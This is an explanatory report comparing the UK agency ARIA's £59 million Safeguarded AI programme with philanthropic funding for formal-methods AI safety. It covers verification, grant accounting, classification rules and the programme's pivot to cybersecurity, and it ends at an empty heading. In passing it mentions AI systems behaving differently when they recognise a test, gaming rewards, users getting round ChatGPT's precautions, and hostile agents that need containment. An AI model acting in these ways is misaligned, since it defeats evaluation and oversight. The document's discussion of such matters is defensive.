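# ARIA and philanthropic spending on formal-methods AI safety compared

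## The two sources of money and how spending is counted

Formal-methods AI safety is work that tries to make AI systems or their outputs safe by stating exactly what they must do and then proving that they do it, or at least quantifying the chance that they fail. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, funds this work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Private donors fund similar research through foundations and other charitable channels. The two sums are hard to compare, partly because people disagree about which research belongs in the category, and partly because a funder can correctly report a single grant at several different values.

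### Formal verification

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on a sample of inputs. Formal verification instead uses a proof that covers every input. *Lecture 1*, the opening notes of a university course on program verification, lists three ingredients: the code, a specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof.

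The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, uses the absolute value of a whole number as its example. The program takes a number x. If x is below zero it returns −x, and otherwise it returns x. Call the result y. The specification is one line:

y ≥ 0, and either y = x or y = −x.

The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive, so both halves of the line hold. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, and both halves hold again. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the program is correct for all of them, which no amount of testing could establish. In Dafny, the programmer writes only the program and the specification. The software searches for the proof and does not compile the program if it cannot find one.

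But suppose the programmer had asked only for y ≥ 0. A program that ignores x and always returns zero would then pass, and its proof would be correct even though the program is useless. With verification, someone has to get the specification right instead of the code, but the specification is usually shorter and easier to read. Proofs can also rest on assumptions about the input, called preconditions in Dafny, and the guarantee holds only when those assumptions do.

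### Guaranteed safe AI

The absolute value example is easy because its specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs. With an AI system that balances an electricity grid, people care mostly about what happens in the world after the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for extending verification to such cases. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce.

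The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and should be cautious where it cannot be exact. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification, given the world model. Its output may be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that converges on the right answer with more computation.

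For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked book of traffic and safety rules, with a smaller core that must hold even in situations nobody planned for. The world model would describe the other road users, the weather, the road and the car's own parts. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and hand over to a backup system if not. The scheme does not depend on how the AI was built, so if the verifier can show that an output is safe, the network that produced it can remain a black box.

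The guarantee is relative to the world model, as a small calculation in the paper illustrates. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system behaves safely for n steps according to the model. Then the system should behave safely in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and about 37 per cent over a thousand, with the shortfall due entirely to possible errors in the model, not in the proof.

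One objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can inspect them. That seems right and is a reason to state assumptions, but it does not show that anyone can state good enough ones for open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of things people might do and checking safety against each. Safety specifications are similarly hard to write. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

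The case for trying anyway is that testing gives weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its precautions within a day. Finding no failures in testing does not show that there are none, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

The other standing objection in 2024 was cost, because proving even simple properties took a great deal of specialised labour. AI has since taken over much of that labour. AI Engineer (2026) describes a data-compression program with a one-sentence requirement, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. AI turned the requirement into a formal specification, which a person reviewed or tried out on inputs. AI then wrote the program and 32,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and an independent checker accepted the proof. People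 are still needed for the specification because, as the absolute value example showed, the checker cannot test whether a specification matches what people meant.

### ARIA

David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote that 2024 paper while working at ARIA, and the agency's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to build what the paper describes. Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* to fund scientific research, particularly research with a high risk of failure. The Act allows the Secretary of State to give ARIA grants, and in practice the money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of Parliament's spending watchdog, audits ARIA's accounts every year, and ministers must lay them before Parliament.

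Ministers fund ARIA but do not choose its research. Under DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA decides which programmes to run, and people with the relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. Ministers can still issue directions on national security grounds. The agreement also commits ARIA to publishing the recipients of its programme funding, with an exception for national security. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use the Act to get more information from the agency.

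Programme Directors, technical specialists whom ARIA hires from universities, companies and non-profits, have most of the discretion. According to ARIA's *Programme Directors*, a director identifies a neglected area (an "opportunity space" in ARIA's terms), refines it with comments from other researchers, and then finds, funds and directs the people to work on it. ARIA's *How we work* distinguishes two kinds of funding within an opportunity space. Programmes are large, coordinated efforts over several years, while opportunity seeds are smaller, less structured awards for ideas that fit the area but not the programme. A seed can therefore pay for formal-methods work outside Safeguarded AI.

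Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA said in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that very little research money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, and that it was directing £59 million over four years to the problem. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check the actions of other AI systems in one application at a time, such as running a power grid. ARIA has since revised both the plan and how it divides the money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still gives the £59 million figure, but the programme now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models, and it applies them mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, is now Programme Director, and Dalrymple stays on as an adviser.

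### Philanthropic funders

Philanthropic money takes more routes, some of which are hard to trace. Foundations are the easiest to follow. The IRS, the American tax authority, separates private foundations from public charities. Private foundations mainly make grants and are typically funded by gifts from one family or company, while public charities raise money from many sources. A large foundation usually has staff who assess proposals, and it may publish a database of its grants.

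A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in and later recommends where the charity should send it. The charity makes the grant in its own name, often without naming the donor, and may do so years after the donor's gift. A count of research spending should include only money that has left the account, because the rest has not yet funded any research.

Regranting bodies collect money from foundations and individuals and pass it on in smaller grants chosen by their own advisers. They can reach a lone researcher whom a big foundation would never hear of. They also make double counting easy. If a foundation gives a regranting body £1 million and the body passes on £900,000, adding up the two grant lists gives £1.9 million, although researchers received only £900,000.

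Individual donors can also give directly to a university group or a non-profit without announcing it, and the only public evidence may be an acknowledgement on the recipient's website. ARIA has agreed to name the recipients of its programme money, but nobody holds private donors as a group to the same standard. A philanthropic total built from published lists will therefore tend to be too low, once any double counting is removed.

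### Why anyone compares the two

This report compares the two sources partly to see how far the research agenda depends on a single government. The 2022 Act gives ARIA some protection, since ministers cannot dissolve it until 2032, ten years after the Act passed. But the Act does not fix a level of funding; it provides only that the Secretary of State "may make grants". ARIA can also redirect money without a minister's involvement. It had planned a second funding call for cyber-physical applications, its term for software that controls physical systems, but dropped the call when it judged that AI progress had overtaken the plan, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects kept their funding to the end of their agreements. Any team that had been preparing for the second call had to look for other funding, and whether it can find any depends largely on philanthropy.

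Private money carries a similar risk. If most of it comes from one family's foundation and that family changes its mind, the damage could be as great as from a government spending review. A ratio of public to private totals doesn't show this risk, because £10 million counts the same whether it comes from one donor or fifty.

The comparison also interests donors deciding where to give. An extra £1 million matters more in a field that spends £2 million a year than in one that spends £50 million, at least if there are researchers free to do the work. It matters less if ARIA would have paid for the same project anyway. ARIA generally doesn't require matching money from others, so a donation does not normally bring in public funding. The Act allows ARIA to accept gifts, so the two sources can mix.

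### Budget, award, expenditure and disbursement

Comparing ARIA's spending with philanthropic spending requires figures that measure the same thing, and funders' figures often do not. In an invented example, a funder sets aside £5 million for a project on verified control software, then negotiates a four-year agreement with a university for £4 million. The team hires slowly and does work costing £600,000 in the first year and £900,000 in the second. The university submits its costs every quarter and the funder pays after checking them, so at the end of the second year the final quarter's £250,000 is still unpaid. The grant could then be reported as £5 million set aside, £4 million awarded, £1.5 million of work done or £1.25 million paid.

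| Term | What it measures | Value on the last day of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money set aside, whether or not anyone has a promise of it | £5 million |
| Award | Full value of the signed agreement | £4 million |
| Expenditure | Cost of the work done so far | £1.5 million |
| Disbursement | Cash paid out so far | £1.25 million |

Each set of accounts covers one year, so the accounts for year two would show expenditure of £900,000. A reader has to add the two years' expenditure to get the £1.5 million.

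The invented funder works much as ARIA does. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the agency records the cost of a grant in the period when the work entitles the recipient to payment. It normally pays in arrears, after verifying the recipient's claim. Where a claim has not yet arrived, ARIA estimates the cost, partly from how earlier projects progressed, so even its audited spending includes some estimates.

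It is not certain that all the money budgeted will be awarded, or that all the money awarded will be spent. According to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency may make no awards at all in a given round of the current cybersecurity call. An award is firmer, but a break clause in ARIA's research agreements lets it stop future payments with 60 days' notice. Parliament also approves a yearly limit on the agency's total spending, which ARIA does not try to reach because it wants to be free to stop failing projects.

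Some funders pay in advance, which reverses the order at the bottom of the table. A foundation that transfers the whole £4 million on signing has disbursed all of it before the researchers start work. ARIA also pays in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

Mixing the terms can make equal spending look very different. If a government agency and a private donor each made a grant identical to the one in the table, someone who took the agency's figure from its budget announcement and the donor's from its payment records would conclude that the government was paying four times as much.

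## Which spending counts as formal-methods AI safety

People can reasonably disagree about which projects that combine AI with formal methods count as AI safety. One project might try to prove that a neural network will never overload a power line, another might use AI to verify a remote-login program, and a third might train a model to prove theorems. Three counts, each wider than the last, show how much total spending depends on which projects are included.

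The narrow count covers work whose stated aim is AI safety and whose method is proof or a quantified guarantee. It includes the formal parts of such a guarantee, such as a language for writing world models, if the project builds them for use on AI systems. The middle count adds work that uses AI tools to verify software and hardware, with safety or security as the stated reason. The broad count adds AI for mathematics, proof-assistant infrastructure (software that people and AI systems use to write machine-checkable proofs) and theory that may later support guarantees.

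Each grant's classification depends on its purpose and its method. The purpose is the one the funder stated when it signed the agreement, or the one the recipient stated if the funder gave none. The method depends on what the project will deliver, however the recipient describes it.

### Six types of work

| Type of work | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Category theory for world models | Narrow if the project delivers part of a guarantee for AI systems, otherwise broad |
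| Neural-network verification | Narrow if the funder's reason is AI safety, middle if it is the safety of a product and AI tools help with the proof |
| AI-written proofs of ordinary software | Middle if the reason is safety or security, otherwise outside |
| Theorem-proving models | Broad |
| Social science attached to a verification programme | Mostly outside; broad if it produces formal methods for setting specifications |
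| Probabilistic guardrails without proofs | Outside |

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, largely ignoring what the things are. In its updated programme thesis of May 2026, ARIA bets that category theory can supply a common language for world models. Engineers use different notations for different systems, such as circuit diagrams for electronics and differential equations for physical motion. An electricity grid needs several notations at once, because its breakers are either open or closed, its voltages vary continuously and its weather is uncertain. A verifier cannot check an AI controller without a formal description of the grid, so the guarantee depends on category theory supplying a language for that description.

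Much of the mathematics ARIA funds may never be applied to an AI system. ARIA likens its ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases, and a theory that general would be useful even if nobody worried about AI. The best test seems to be how close a project comes to an actual guarantee. A project that defines a certificate for checking AI controllers belongs in the narrow count, while one that studies the philosophy of category theory belongs in the broad count, even if the same programme pays for both.

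Neural-network verification is easier to call AI safety because the proof is about the AI system itself. Suppose a network controls the voltage on a grid, and engineers want to know that the voltage always settles after a disturbance. They look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state of the grid that keeps falling until the voltage is back to normal. If such a function exists, the voltage must settle. Writing one by hand for a large neural controller is impractical, but engineers can train a second network to propose one and then check the proposal, which is much easier than finding it. ARIA calls the result a neural certificate.

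A sceptic could answer that this work is control engineering. Engineers used Lyapunov functions long before they used neural controllers, and a grid operator would want the same assurance about any controller. A proof about voltage also doesn't carry over to a general-purpose model that writes code and gives advice. The funder's reason for supporting the work therefore has to determine which count includes it.

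AI-written proofs of ordinary software have become much easier to produce. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA notes that people took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models, given only the specifications, produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. The verified compression program that AI Engineer described is a more recent example.

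The argument for including this work is that code is an output of AI, and a proof makes that output safe to use when nobody has time to read it. But the proof covers only the program, and an AI agent that writes a flawless compression program could still delete its user's files. The narrow count leaves this work out because, if every verified program written by an AI counted as AI safety, the label would soon cover most of software verification. All three counts exclude a company that verifies its billing system only to cut support costs.

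Some of the money is not philanthropy either. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that a London startup raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The work fits the middle count, but Tallinn's firm Metaplanet invested in the company rather than donating to it, so a total of donations should exclude the money.

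The case for including theorem-proving models is that they automate the search for proofs, which used to be the most laborious part of verification. A proof checker also accepts only arguments that cover every case, so a model has fewer ways to earn its reward without doing the task, as Dalrymple pointed out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). But a better prover is also a more capable AI, and AI companies build provers without help from safety donors. Dalrymple and his colleagues dropped ARIA's own machine-learning strand because they expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive anyway. A grant for such a model may therefore add little safety beyond what would have come without it.

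Somebody has to decide how much risk a grid controller may take before anyone can write the limit into a specification. ARIA funds social science research on how people with conflicting interests could agree on such limits, including bargaining formulas that combine their preferences. A proof that a system respects a limit is not worth much if the people who bear the risk would reject the limit. However, interviews, deliberation and institutional design are not formal methods, and most people would call the same project governance research if another funder paid for it. The broad count can include a bargaining formula that feeds into a specification, as supporting theory, but it excludes research on how institutions should govern the tools.

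Guardrails are software that screens what goes into or comes out of a model, often using a second model to estimate how likely a message is to be harmful. Their purpose is AI safety, but this report excludes them from formal-methods spending because their measured error rates don't rest on a stated model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to produce a probability instead of a full proof, but that probability is based on such a model. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful messages in a test may catch far fewer once attackers adapt to it, and it has no stated model that limits how far the rate can fall.

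A guardrail project can still enter the narrow count if, for AI safety reasons, it proves something about the system around the filter. ARIA's cybersecurity call gives the example of a proof that every output must pass through a chain of filters, with no route around them. Existing products such as NeMo Guardrails have filters but no such proof. Even with the proof, individual filters could still misclassify a message.

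### Purpose against method

Classifying spending by the funder's purpose alone would count everything a safety programme pays for. According to ARIA, one Safeguarded AI team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. All of this counts as AI safety by purpose, but judged by method, the interviews are market research, and the models might be part of a guarantee if somebody later verifies an AI system against them.

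Sorting by method alone produces the opposite error. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, announced a proof that seL4 prevents an application from obtaining information without authorisation on a widely used type of processor. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and the stated benefit is that an attack on an unimportant application cannot spread to a critical one. ARIA cites seL4 in its cybersecurity call as groundwork for containing AI agents, so the same proof could be part of an AI safety project.

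Neither AI safety nor AI tools appears in the announcement, so the project falls outside all three counts. If Proofcraft had used AI to find the proof, the project would enter the middle count even though its purpose and theorem would be the same. This is awkward, but without the condition about AI tools, the middle count would include decades of verification research unrelated to AI, and the comparison would become one about computer security.

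Searching grant titles for keywords would pick up unrelated projects. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects on "verification" in the physical world, including markers printed deep inside a machine part and signatures in the genome of an organism. None of these projects concerns proofs about AI systems. Searching for the name of ARIA's main programme would miss other projects that may qualify. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the neighbouring Scaling Trust programme, backed by nearly £50 million, aims to replace empirical evidence with "theory-driven guarantees" about how AI agents coordinate. Some of its projects could meet the narrow definition, depending on what the teams prove.

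Requiring both a purpose and a method removes many of these mistakes, but it relies on people describing their work honestly. A mathematician has reason to stress AI controllers when applying to an AI safety fund, and may not mention them when describing the same research to a mathematics funder. The method must therefore be identified from what the project will deliver. If a project's only link to AI safety is a sentence in the proposal's introduction, it belongs in the broad count at most.

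### Mixed grants and changes of plan

Many donors give to whole organisations. For example, a foundation might give £1 million in general support to a non-profit with ten researchers, two of whom write proofs about AI systems while the rest study policy. Counting the whole grant as formal-methods spending would include the salaries of the eight policy researchers. Counting a fifth of it assumes that the organisation spreads the money evenly, which may be false if another donor already pays for the policy team.

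A published budget is the best basis for splitting a grant, and staff numbers are a rough substitute. Where neither exists, the estimate should be a range from zero to the whole grant. Picking a convenient percentage instead makes the total look more precise than the evidence supports.

Government money has to be split the same way. Safeguarded AI is also a mixed programme, funding abstract mathematics, software and social science from one budget. Counting its full budget while splitting every grant to a non-profit would exaggerate the government's share.

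If a programme's current purpose decided the category, a project could also stop counting as AI safety after the funder had signed, even if the work stayed the same. ARIA used to place Safeguarded AI in an opportunity space called Mathematics for Safe AI and now places it in one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, with "societal resilience" as the stated goal. But the descriptions of the theory work are identical in ARIA's older list of projects and its newer one, *Funded projects*. ARIA also said that the change of plan did not affect its tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

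This comparison classifies each grant by its purpose at signing. If the funder and recipient later amend the agreement to change that purpose, the unspent money moves to the new category. New awards are classified by the purpose the funder gives at the time. Classifying grants by results would be worse, because it would count a theory project that led to a guarantee as AI safety but exclude an equally serious attempt that failed.

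### Is verified cyber defence AI safety?

Cybersecurity is now ARIA's main application, so whether to count the programme depends heavily on whether cyber defence is AI safety. ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but in its updated thesis it says timely international agreement has become less likely. It had also assumed that developers might keep high-risk models out of public hands, and it now thinks AI progress has disproved this. If anyone can obtain a capable AI attacker, strengthening a water system protects it in a way that making one company's model safe does not, because the attack can come from another model.

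AI models are already good at finding software vulnerabilities. ARIA's cybersecurity call reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers ordinarily have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders must fix them all. ARIA argues that proof can reverse this advantage for "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to software. Such an attack relies on finding an input that makes the software do something its designers did not intend, and a proof that covers every input can show that no such input exists.

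Verified software has a stronger claim to count as AI safety than ordinary security work does. Testing a login server against today's hackers gives little assurance about a future AI that is better at hacking than any person. A proof that nobody can open a session without valid credentials holds regardless of the attacker's ability, if the specification and assumptions are right. Few other safety measures have that property. AI can also write such proofs without needing to be trusted, because a small checker rejects the bad ones.

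Officials also connect the two subjects. The Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. On the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Ammann describes her field as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience", which covers making AI trustworthy and making society harder to damage.

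The strongest objection to counting verified cyber defence as AI safety is that it would be worth funding, and would look much the same, even if AI posed no danger. DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed a decade ago in its HACMS programme that formally verified software could protect a helicopter from skilled attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre paid for proofs about seL4 for similar reasons. Such proofs constrain the software under attack but do not change the attacking AI. Nor do they stop a model from deceiving its users or giving dangerous advice over a verified connection.

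ARIA's own account of the limits supports the objection. Pure cyber excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or read secrets from a machine's physical behaviour. ARIA puts pure cyber at 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs everywhere would not prevent most of that cost. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete, so it plans to pay an independent team to attack the verified systems. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the open-source tools to train models that reason better, which might make later verification cheaper but would also make the models more capable in general.

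A looser definition would also have odd results for government spending. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, describes a separate sum for AI cyber defence in the government's October 2026 plans. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the same package has an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. All three sums would qualify if AI safety meant any defence that AI makes more urgent, but none would count as formal-methods spending without evidence of proofs.

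Verified cyber defence can reduce the harm that AI does, but the objection is right that most of the work makes software safe from AI rather than making AI systems safe. The difference is in what each theorem is about. One of ARIA's suggested targets is an SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to remote machines. The theorem would be that a stranger cannot get in by sending it arbitrary data. Another target is a runtime for AI agents, in which each agent needs an unforgeable token for every file or tool it uses. Its theorem would be that an agent, even a hostile one, can never exceed the authority in its tokens.

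The agent runtime belongs in the narrow count and the SSH server in the middle count. Proofs that protect a model's weights from theft or force its outputs through a filter also belong in the narrow count, because they concern the AI system directly. ARIA says its eight cyber projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, so each project has to be classified separately.

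### Three invented grants

Suppose grant A gives a university £2 million to prove limits on how often a neural controller can fail, and the funder's stated reason is AI safety. Grant B gives a company £3 million to write and verify a login server with AI tools, for security. Grant C gives a non-profit £5 million for general support. The non-profit's published budget shows a fifth of its spending going to proofs about AI agents, two fifths to theorem-proving models and two fifths to policy.

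| Grant | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neural controller | £2 million | £2 million | £2 million |
| B: login server | £0 | £3 million | £3 million |
| C: general support | £1 million | £1 million | £3 million |
| Total | £3 million | £6 million | £8 million |

The funders awarded £10 million, but even the broad total is £8 million because no definition includes the policy work. If the non-profit had published no budget, grant C could add anywhere from nothing to £5 million in each column. The narrow total would then be between £2 million and £7 million, and the middle and broad totals would both be between £5 million and £10 million. One missing budget can therefore affect the total more than the choice of definition does.

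Suppose a government agency made grant B and private donors made the other two. Under the narrow count, the government pays nothing and the donors pay £3 million. Under the middle count, each pays £3 million. Under the broad count, the government pays £3 million and the donors pay £5 million. Someone could therefore use accurate figures to argue that the field depends on private money, by choosing the narrow count, or that funding is evenly balanced, by choosing the middle one.

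Finally, suppose the university has spent £1.2 million of grant A when it and the funder agree to drop the neural controller and use AI to verify a firewall instead. The remaining £800,000 no longer counts towards the narrow total, which falls from £3 million to £2.2 million. The middle total stays at £6 million because it includes both the old project and the new one.

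## ARIA's announcements: the £59 million plan and its revisions

In its launch statement, ARIA said it was directing £59 million to researchers and engineers over four years. ARIA's website dates the statement 12 November 2024, but it was almost certainly written in April, because it describes the programme's first funding call as open, and that call ran from 11 April to 28 May. On 3 December 2026, ARIA still described the programme as "Backed by £59m". By then, ARIA had cancelled the largest award in the plan, dropped a later call, changed the programme's director and moved its applications work into a field it had set aside in 2024.

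The programme is also slightly shorter than the launch statement suggests. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA dates it from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, about three and a half years. For comparison with donors' annual giving, the yearly average is about £15 million based on the launch statement and about £17 million based on the revised dates. Neither average describes any particular year, because ARIA opened a small theory call first and larger calls later.

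### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA split the original programme into three technical areas, or TAs. TA1 would build tools for writing world models and safety specifications, TA2 would develop the machine learning to use them, and TA3 would apply the results in industries such as energy. ARIA divided TA1 into theory (TA1.1), a software platform (TA1.2), user interfaces (TA1.3) and social and institutional questions (TA1.4). The table uses the original numbering, which ARIA changed in 2026.

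| Opened | Call | Purpose | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | TA1.1 | Mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5 million for the first year |
| 7 August 2024 | TA3, phase 1 | Pilot studies of possible applications | £5.4 million |
| 15 October 2024 | TA1.4, phase 1 | Research on how society should set specifications and govern the tools | £3.4 million |
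| 11 February 2025 | TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Software platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million |
| 2 April 2025 | TA2, phase 1 | Proposals for a new machine-learning organisation | £1 million |
| 25 June 2025 | TA2, phase 2 | The organisation itself | £18 million (cancelled) |
| 20 May 2026 | Cybersecurity, first call | Verified security software, and a team to attack it | £20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | Cybersecurity, rolling call | More teams to build verified software | Part of the same £20 million |

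The first five sums add up to £27.5 million, but they do not all cover the same thing. The theory figure is for one year only, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards from it. ARIA's contract notice estimated its value at £2.9 million before VAT, and adding VAT at 20 per cent gives the £3.5 million in the table. ARIA says the £5.4 million for TA3 also includes VAT where it applies. Up to a sixth of these two sums could therefore be tax.

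ARIA described the £3.4 million for social science as an estimate of the available budget, and planned a separate second phase to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. The £14.2 million was for three to six teams working for 27 or 30 months, but ARIA planned to review each team after 12 months and close any project with no viable way forward, so a team might not receive its full award.

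ARIA also planned a second phase of TA3, in which two to four teams would turn their pilots into working products. ARIA puts its cost at £8.4 million in the summary of the 2024 call and £8.2 million later in the same document. Using the lower figure, the original plan looks like this:

| Part of the plan | Sum |
|---|---|
| The first five calls | £27.5 million |
| TA2, phase 2 | £18 million |
| TA3, phase 2 | £8.2 million |
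| Everything else | £5.3 million |
| Total | £59 million |

The remaining £5.3 million had to cover the theory teams after their first year and the second phase of the social science. At their first-year rate of spending, the theory teams alone would have used it up in about eighteen months. The original plan therefore fits within the £59 million, with little to spare.

### The £18 million organisation

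ARIA intended its largest award for an organisation that did not yet exist. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited individuals and companies to help found a body in Britain to carry out the programme's machine-learning research. The new body would further train an existing advanced AI model to help experts write world models, reason from those models, check whether a plan is safe and train controllers with guarantees. ARIA expected the staff to work in a secure environment and protect most of their inventions as trade secrets, because the same capabilities could do serious harm if they leaked.

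The selection had two phases. In April 2025 ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. It warned that it had a high bar for the main award and might "choose to fund zero teams". In June ARIA opened the £18 million competition to all teams, including those that had not taken part in the first phase. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit to do the research but could not host it themselves.

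Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's share, if ARIA made the award. ARIA doesn't normally ask for matching money, but here a private donation could have helped to bring in public funding. With the minimum contribution from donors, the organisation would have started with £21.6 million. When ARIA withdrew the £18 million, any donors who had made pledges conditional on the award were free to spend the money elsewhere.

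Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the outcome on 17 November. On 28 November ARIA instead published an interview in which Dalrymple, then Programme Director, explained why it had stopped the selection.

### Why ARIA cancelled it

Dalrymple's main reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, supported this. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not to one surprising release. If AI companies were going to develop most of the necessary capabilities anyway, funding a separate team to do so had become much less valuable.

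Dalrymple therefore thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they did not stop the process immediately. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could, so close to the deadline. Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, agreed during a call to stop it. Dalrymple's argument was about what any team could add, so the cancellation is not evidence that the applicants were weak.

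His forecast about capabilities has held up well. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. That test did not involve proofs, but the verified compression program showed that AI can now write long proofs too. A specialist organisation that began work in January 2026 would have had to compete with general-purpose models improving every few months.

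Dalrymple's case for cancelling the £18 million award rested on the research. It is weaker for the award's other aim, which was to show how an organisation could handle dangerous capabilities responsibly, with strong security and a board whose only duty was to keep its technology in the service of society. ARIA treated plans for governance and security as a central criterion for the award, alongside technical ability. Better models from AI companies do not provide such an organisation, and arguably make one more useful. Cancelling the award also ended this experiment in governance.

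The cancellation also left a gap in the plan for the tools. According to the timetable in the £18 million call, the new organisation would have approved the requirements for the software platform in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of its code in August or September 2027. Somebody else now has to maintain the code after the programme ends. ARIA lists this as an open question in its 2026 thesis, along with documentation, standards and building a community of contributors. Maintenance costs less than development but continues indefinitely, and the maintainers may ask philanthropic donors, among others, to pay for it.

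### More money for tools

ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1. The tools were originally meant for proving things about AI that controls physical systems, such as a power grid. In the November interview, Dalrymple said he now wanted them to cover software and hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people could audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. He also wanted the tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects with little supervision.

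Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Water systems, power grids and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect these connections without requiring operators to rebuild the systems on either side. He preferred this kind of project to another industrial pilot partly because software teams get results faster, and he now expected AI to change society sooner than he had when the programme began.

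The wider scope makes the £18 million harder to trace than a single award to a named organisation would have been. Money added to several tooling projects could appear in ARIA's records as new awards, increases to old ones, or longer contracts. ARIA's thesis confirms the transfer and describes TA1 as fully funded by May 2026, but it does not divide the £18 million among TA1's four parts, so some of it could have gone to mathematics that belongs only in the broad count.

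### The move to cybersecurity

In November 2025 ARIA had not yet decided what to do about applications. Nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, were working on the first phase of TA3, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They had until March 2026 to study their industries' needs, find data and write test problems for the tool builders. ARIA would then have chosen a few applications for the second phase.

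ARIA later dropped that second phase, worth £8.2 million or £8.4 million, and made cybersecurity the main application. It said it might extend a few of the existing pilots that had made exceptional progress. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA still hopes to reach industrial applications in energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another applications call in 2027.

The choice of cybersecurity reversed an earlier judgement. In the August 2024 call, ARIA acknowledged that verified software was highly suitable for a simple version of its method but left it out of the programme's focus. It explained that the AI community already thought such work possible and valuable, whereas ARIA exists to change what people think is possible. Less than two years later, its new applications call would fund only verified software.

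One could object that ARIA was right the first time, because if the field already believed in verified software, private funders were more likely to pay for it and public money would add less. ARIA answers in its May 2026 call that AI has made both attacks and proofs easier. The call excludes projects in which AI is not central, so ARIA is at least trying to avoid paying for verification that specialists could already have done without AI. It is much harder to tell whether donors or companies would have paid for the same projects anyway.

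### A new director and new numbers

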